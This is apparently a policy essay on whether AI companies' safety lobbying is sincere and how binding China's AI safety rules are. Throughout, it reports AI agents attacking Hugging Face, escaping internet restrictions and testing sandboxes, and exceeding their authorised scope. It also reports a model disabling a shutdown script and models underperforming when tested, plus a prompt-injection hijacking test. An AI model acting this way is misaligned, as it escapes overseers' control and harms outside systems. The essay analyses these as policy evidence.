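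OpenAI has also changed its position. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models. By March 2025 his company wanted a "purely voluntary" scheme. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI sold access to closed models throughout, so its business model doesn't explain either change. The first fits the politics of Washington under a new president who disliked regulation. The second came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave the company new evidence of danger and new legal worries.

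Anthropic was more consistent on chip controls. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Framework, two weeks before officials announced that they would not enforce it. When the Action Plan appeared in July, Anthropic praised much of it but still called strict export controls crucial. This consistency suggests that Anthropic believes in the controls, but a commercial interest in them would also explain it.

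### Lobbying on particular bills

Companies disclose their total lobbying spending and the bills they discussed in federal lobbying reports, but they do not have to state which side they took. Public letters and leaked drafts are more useful for determining their positions.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic weakened a safety bill, and defenders could fairly say that it ended up supporting a bill its main competitors opposed.

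In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this in The New York Times in June and asked for a federal disclosure law instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The law would require developers of powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. Anthropic already published this information, so the law would have required little change from it. But Amodei argued that companies might stop publishing voluntarily as models became more powerful, and a law would also prevent Anthropic from stopping.

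A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices reached the press in the autumn of 2026. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft fell far short of that standard. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

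The draft is mixed evidence on whether safety proposals follow commercial interests. Its power to block models would have covered Claude too, but it also included relief from state laws, which OpenAI and Google had requested in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay opposes a broad override of state laws.

Companies might also gain influence by flooding officials with technical information that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. They used software to extract every source the comments cited, then compared types of commenter. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small group of organisations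 made over half of all citations to a commenter's own work. Anthropic's 2025 submission also contains some self-citation, with four of its first six footnotes citing the company or Amodei.

This is evidence against one kind of regulatory capture in only one channel. The study does not cover private meetings, and a citation count does not measure influence. Tran and colleagues note earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured the regulator.

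### Acts that cost money or speed

What a company does is better evidence of motive than what it asks for, provided that a company interested only in profit would probably have acted differently. A standard rule of probability makes this precise:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere company would do it ÷ chance that a purely commercial one would)

If someone starts with even odds that a company is sincere about safety rather than purely commercial, a warning about open models from a seller of closed ones should barely change those odds, because the seller would probably give it either way. But if a sincere company would delay its next model 60 percent of the time and a purely commercial one 20 percent of the time, a delay raises the odds of sincerity to three to one, or a 75 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but each act below can be judged the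 same way, by comparing how likely a sincere company and a purely commercial one would be to do it.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent. The estimate is the company's own, but the loss was probably real. A company with purely commercial motives might have accepted it anyway to make distillation harder or to please Washington. The ban is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about China, but much weaker evidence that it was worried about AI escaping control.

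Embedded evaluators cost little money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had almost the same access to Anthropic's new models as employees since mid-October 2026. The Indian Express reported that Amodei had promised such evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. But the company gives up control over bad news, to an extent that depends on whether METR can publish findings Anthropic would rather keep private.

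Outsiders who cannot work inside a company often cannot tell whether it has kept a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence. Anthropic got credit for publishing tests of its models' hacking skills and ability to copy themselves. It got none for empowering its trust and safety team, because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Anthropic may have neglected the team or merely not written about it, and an evaluator working inside the company could find out which.

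The training pauses of 2026 were more expensive. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that after one of OpenAI's agents got past internet restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped the affected run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

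These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and a company that cared only about money would also have had good reasons to stop. Suppose a two-week pause costs $1 billion in delayed sales but halves a 10 percent chance of another incident that would cost $30 billion in damages, lost customers and new regulation. The pause reduces expected losses by $1.5 billion, which is more than it costs. If a purely commercial company would have paused half the time and one sincerely concerned about safety 60 percent of the time, then someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the pause, put the chance that the company is sincere at only about 55 percent.

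OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This probably hurt OpenAI's business more than a short pause would have, because competitors kept releasing models. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back.

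Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is better evidence of motives beyond profit, because Amodei said no incident had caused it, and a purely commercial company would have been less likely to delay without one. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker. The company is using the time partly to improve its security and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, Punto Informatico reports. Some of that work also serves its commercial interests, since it protects a valuable product from theft.

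Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry makes all such acts harder to interpret. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Customers sometimes respond the same way. If he is right, careful behaviour attracts employees and customers, which partly offsets its commercial disadvantages. This helps spread careful behaviour, but it also gives a cynical company a reason to copy it.

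### Promises dropped and shares for sale

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in cases where a competitor is close, which is when such a promise matters most. Its defenders can argue that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take the lead. That may be right, but the same argument could have been made when Anthropic first made the promise. By the time it changed the policy, competition was fiercer and the promise was more expensive to keep. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and nine months later it delayed a model although its policy no longer required it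 to. The delay was real restraint, but it was voluntary, and the company can end such restraint whenever it likes.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. The launch did not break a promise, because Amodei had asked for coordinated pacing rather than a halt, but it showed that he was not yet willing to give up a major product while competitors kept theirs. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

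Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India reports that Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft paperwork to American regulators, and finds no evidence that Amodei timed his essay to the sale. The listing may matter more afterwards, because investors who bought shares expecting rapid growth may object to a long delay, and executives who own shares would lose money too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its mission against profit but does not require them to choose the mission.

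### When interest and argument agree

Nvidia argues for selling more chips to China and Anthropic argues for selling fewer, and each position suits the company's commercial interests. This doesn't show that either argument is wrong, since the same objection would count against both of these opposing positions. Whether chip controls slow Chinese military AI depends on chips, factories and smuggling.

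A company's business can also follow from its beliefs. Amodei worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Someone who already thought powerful models were dangerous would probably choose to sell access to them rather than publish their weights, and that choice would later let the company profit from rules against open weights. An outsider therefore can't tell from the match between a company's interests and its arguments which came first.

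A company's commercial interest is still a good reason to check its evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study that found opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research that wasn't peer-reviewed or came from people with conflicts of interest. Anthropic's figures on R1 and Mythos Preview deserved the same suspicion when it published them. Government testers in the United States and Britain later got results consistent with those figures, which made Anthropic's motives much less relevant to whether people should believe the claims.

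To show its sincerity, a company would have to accept a loss it could not expect to recover through sales, recruitment or avoided lawsuits, and let somebody else decide when the loss ends. Nvidia could ask the US government to restrict a profitable chip that the company is still free to sell. If Meta's own tests found a dangerous skill in a model that developers want, it could withhold the weights. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market until outside testers approve it, even if Google releases a better model first. Anthropic has said it will judge for itself in January whether its next model is ready for training. It could instead give that decision to the six METR researchers already working inside the company.

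## Do Chinese safety rules bind Chinese developers?

Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but admitted only invited users until 31 August, when it opened the service to everyone with regulators' approval. No federal rule has made an American company wait for permission to launch a chatbot. Chinese AI rules delay Chinese companies and cost them money, so they pass the own-side test more easily than most measures in this dispute. But the approval process mostly concerns what a chatbot might say. Officials have dealt with the dangers that worry Amodei mainly through guidance.

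Writers in English tend to use "AI safety rules" for China's laws, technical standards and advice alike. The table groups the main documents by legal force.

| Document | Date | Force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In effect since August 2023 | Binding | What public AI services produce |
| Labelling measures | In effect since September 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
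| Revised Cybersecurity Law | In effect since January 2026 | Binding, but general about AI | Support for AI, ethics, risk monitoring |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidelines; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Agents that misbehave or escape control |
| Rules on human-like services | In effect since July 2026 | Binding | Companion chatbots |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and September 2026 | Not binding | Risks ranging from biased data to loss of human control |

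### What a developer must do before release

Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the 2023 measures, which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice this includes any general-purpose chatbot. The procedure works roughly like this:

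1. The developer tests its training data and its model's answers, or pays an outside assessor to do it.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them and tries out the model.
3. The provincial office forwards the application to the national regulator.
4. If the national regulator accepts the application, it gives the service a filing number.

An app that only calls another developer's filed model needs a simpler registration with the local office. Either way, the operator must prominently display the model's name and number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

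The test details come from the 2024 TC260 standard that CSET translated, which became a national standard in November 2025 with some changes. The 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a third set, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

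Only part of the testing that the standard requires is political. Eight of the 31 risks come under violations of "core socialist values", and the developer needs at least 50 questions on each, or 400 in total, which is a fifth of the minimum bank. Even these eight are not all political, since they include pornography and the promotion of terrorism as well as subversion and separatism. Nine more risks are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of copyright, privacy and business ethics.

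None of the 31 is about helping someone design a biological weapon or about a model escaping its developer's control. The clause about models that deceive people or copy themselves has no test questions or pass mark. A model could therefore pass every scored test and still be very good at breaking into computers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) similarly conclude that control of politically sensitive content is the core driver of China's binding AI rules as a whole, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a lesser part.

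The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a Chinese company's agents did the same, the company might face charges under China's hacking laws, but the measures would not require it to file anything before the test.

### Labels and companion chatbots

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when it is present. These rules burden Chinese companies, including some that do not develop AI.

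The rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional ties with users. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have required such chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours, and a human employee to take over when a user spoke of suicide. Shortly before the final rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing products.

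These withdrawals are good evidence that the rules bind. They are also hard to explain as industrial policy, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese companies gained no customers from them. The filing requirement, by contrast, gives domestic developers some protection in return for complying, because it makes it hard for any foreign chatbot to enter the market.

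### Filings and penalties

The regulator publishes new totals every two months. The table combines its latest notice with the earlier figures in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Total by | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

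In four months the number of filed services grew by 26 percent and the number of registered apps by 60 percent. The 133 services filed in September and October included one human-like service. Regulators cleared about two services a day in those months, so the system is evidently not holding back the industry much. Sheehan wrote in July 2026 that China built the world's most extensive AI regulations in a way that "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". But the totals include only successful applications, and without the number that regulators refused or delayed, nobody can tell whether the tests are easy or developers have learned to pass them.

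Figures on punishment are rarer. In June 2025 the regulator announced that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The targets included apps that make fake nude pictures, tools for cloning voices and services that had not made the required filing. The regulator therefore enforces its rules against small operators on a large scale, but the figures do not show it holding back a leading laboratory's model because of a dangerous capability.

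Wang Zhiwei, who works at the regulator's data and technology centre, said there was an urgent need for routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### The framework and its three versions

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has updated the framework every September since.

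Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already contained a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. But it gave little practical detail. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

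Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. It also warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and advised developers to keep such sensitive material out of their training data. For emergencies, it suggested "circuit breakers" and a single control to stop the system. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they are unsatisfied with its proposed remedy, which is to better assess flaws that spread from one model to another.

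TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, calls for vigilance, citing signs that AI is already accelerating its own development as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. Earlier versions presented loss of control as a future possibility. The Straits Times reports that version 2.0 also introduced a principle of preventing it. Version 3.0 keeps that principle, stating that AI must always remain under human control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans.

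The new version also describes specific failures: a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It does not name the companies, but the last example closely matches the Hugging Face attack. TC260's experts were evidently following the same incidents as safety researchers in California.

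However, the framework also lists American export controls, without naming the United States, among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It treats preventing risk as the starting point of governance but calls innovation and development the "first priority". A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews notes that the framework also includes items missing from American lists of frontier risks, such as cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security.

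### What force the framework has

TC260 wrote version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Foreign Ministry describes the framework's contents as recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A developer can ignore the warning about self-improvement without breaking any rule.

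The framework could still have some practical effect. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A company that depends on the same regulator for its next filing has reason to pay attention to the framework.

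Guidance in China can also become binding quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling, took effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But labelling was fairly easy to standardise, because it suited the government's existing interest in controlling information and engineers knew how to do it. A standard that guarantees a very capable model will stay under control would be harder to write, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

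In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. They tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and say that users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first.

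### A network that represents China abroad

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its experts include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

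*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions. The association does not test models itself and imposes no requirements on developers. Several of its members test models, including for help with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government supports the association largely because it wants to take part in global talks, even though many of the experts seem genuinely worried about AI's risks.

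One surprising member is an industry ministry research centre that coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The centre has little experience of AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to advocate for development.

The British institute tested Mythos Preview and published what it found. No Chinese body is known to have both the duty to test the hacking abilities of a similar model from DeepSeek, if it trained one, and the power to block its release. The association could still have influence because several people in it advise the government.

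### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge to set up safety teams, have people try to break their models, protect data, be more open about how their systems work, and study frontier risks. The pledge sets no capability level at which a company must stop, and it has no penalties.

Zhipu AI (now also called Z.AI) made a more demanding promise at the Seoul summit in 2024. It and other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined which risks would be intolerable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found 12 companies with such published policies, none of them Chinese. American companies have also broken or weakened promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but outsiders can at least compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one.

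Chinese researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary safety framework for developers in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and lower "yellow lines" for early warning.

Companies are investing in the process that version 3.0 warns about. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0's release, Z.AI said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round (up to $3 billion) on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Four days later, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The researchers called for strict safeguards, including verified testing environments, but also argued that automated AI research could give developers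 a competitive advantage. Two of the three institutions belong to CnAISDA.

### Tests of Chinese models

The best-known outside tests come from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, then counted how often the agent followed them. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running on the American frontier models. R1-0528 also answered malicious requests at a high rate, but the hijacking result matters more for loss of control, because a hijacked agent can send emails or run programs without its user's knowledge.

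CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced them as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. American officials, too, can put political content into a safety evaluation. CAISI counted how often each model repeated Communist Party narratives it considered misleading, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American models. But the hijacking result does not depend on anyone's politics, and other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test.

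DeepSeek's own evaluation partly matches CAISI's. In its September 2025 Nature paper on R1, the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior with DeepSeek's external filter added. Chinese users of DeepSeek's service get the filter, but people who download the weights get only the model. China's rules on public services therefore do little to protect an American hospital or a Brazilian bank that runs a Chinese model itself.

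In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models, all now more than a year old, against its own framework. The tests covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory set these lines itself, and it had reason to report good news because it has government backing and develops its own models. Still, a Chinese state-backed institution(the laboratory) tested Chinese models for the catastrophic risks missing from the official list of 31.

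There is less evidence about newer models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed its testing sandbox, The Straits Times reports. Britain is a close American ally, but the institute has also published unflattering results about American models. The finding suggests that Chinese models can misbehave in the same way as OpenAI's, though it is impossible to say how often without knowing the number of attempts and the design of the sandbox.

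The Future of Life Institute grades companies' practices instead of their models. For its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, independent experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Z.AI got a D, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta got a D−. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so its grades are harsh for everyone. In an earlier edition, it admitted that the index rewards voluntary policies and public disclosure, which matter less in a country where companies answer to a regulator. That is a fair excuse for a company's silence about content filters, but a weaker one for silence about biological weapons, which the regulator's scored tests do not cover.

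Weak safeguards sometimes help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

### The AI law that keeps slipping

In 2023 and again in 2024, China's State Council, or cabinet, planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature. In 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's success, it dropped the draft from its plans and promised only to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development".

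The 2026 plan promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But the 14 drafts it schedules for submission to the legislature do not include an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The legislature's own plan calls for the relevant bodies to research and draft a law but sets no date, Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports. The planning agency promised faster progress in July and again in November, when Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

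The most obvious explanation is concern for growth. The law's working title is about development, the agency promoting it is responsible for the economy, and Legal Daily ran a headline urging legislators to give innovation a prominent place. A more innocent explanation is that China has preferred to begin with small, quick rules on particular problems, which is how Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described its approach to the newspaper. A comprehensive law written in 2023 would have contained little about agents, and officials can revise a set of measures faster than the legislature can amend a law.

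China has AI rules despite the delay. But it lacks a law that could cover a model's development before anyone offers it to the public, which is when recursive self-improvement and escapes from testing would happen.

### Heavier rules or lighter ones

China regulates its companies more heavily than the United States does when it comes to hazards from products offered to the public. It requires assessments before launch and labels on content, limits companion chatbots, and has accepted that these rules delay some products and lead to the withdrawal of others.

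On catastrophic risk, the two countries are much closer, and the United States may be ahead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. China has no binding equivalent yet. But SB 53 is a state law that Congress could override, and the federal government relies on voluntary schemes, so neither national government has given up much to reduce the risks it describes as most serious.

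The charge that Beijing loosens its rules when growth is at stake is partly right. Regulators softened the 2023 measures between the draft and the final text, and the AI law was delayed just as Chinese models became competitive. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. But the 2026 rules on AI companions came while officials were pushing hard for AI throughout the economy. Officials seem much more willing to restrict particular products that threaten social order or children than to restrict the training of better models.

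On 1 September Wang Lihong, the senior official at the internet regulator, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape a sandbox and attack real systems. The mandatory standard on agents would be the first binding Chinese rule aimed at that danger if it covered agents inside a company's own laboratory. Enforcing it there would require inspectors with access to the laboratory. China has not proposed embedded evaluators, and its current standards allow but do not require developers to hire outside assessors.
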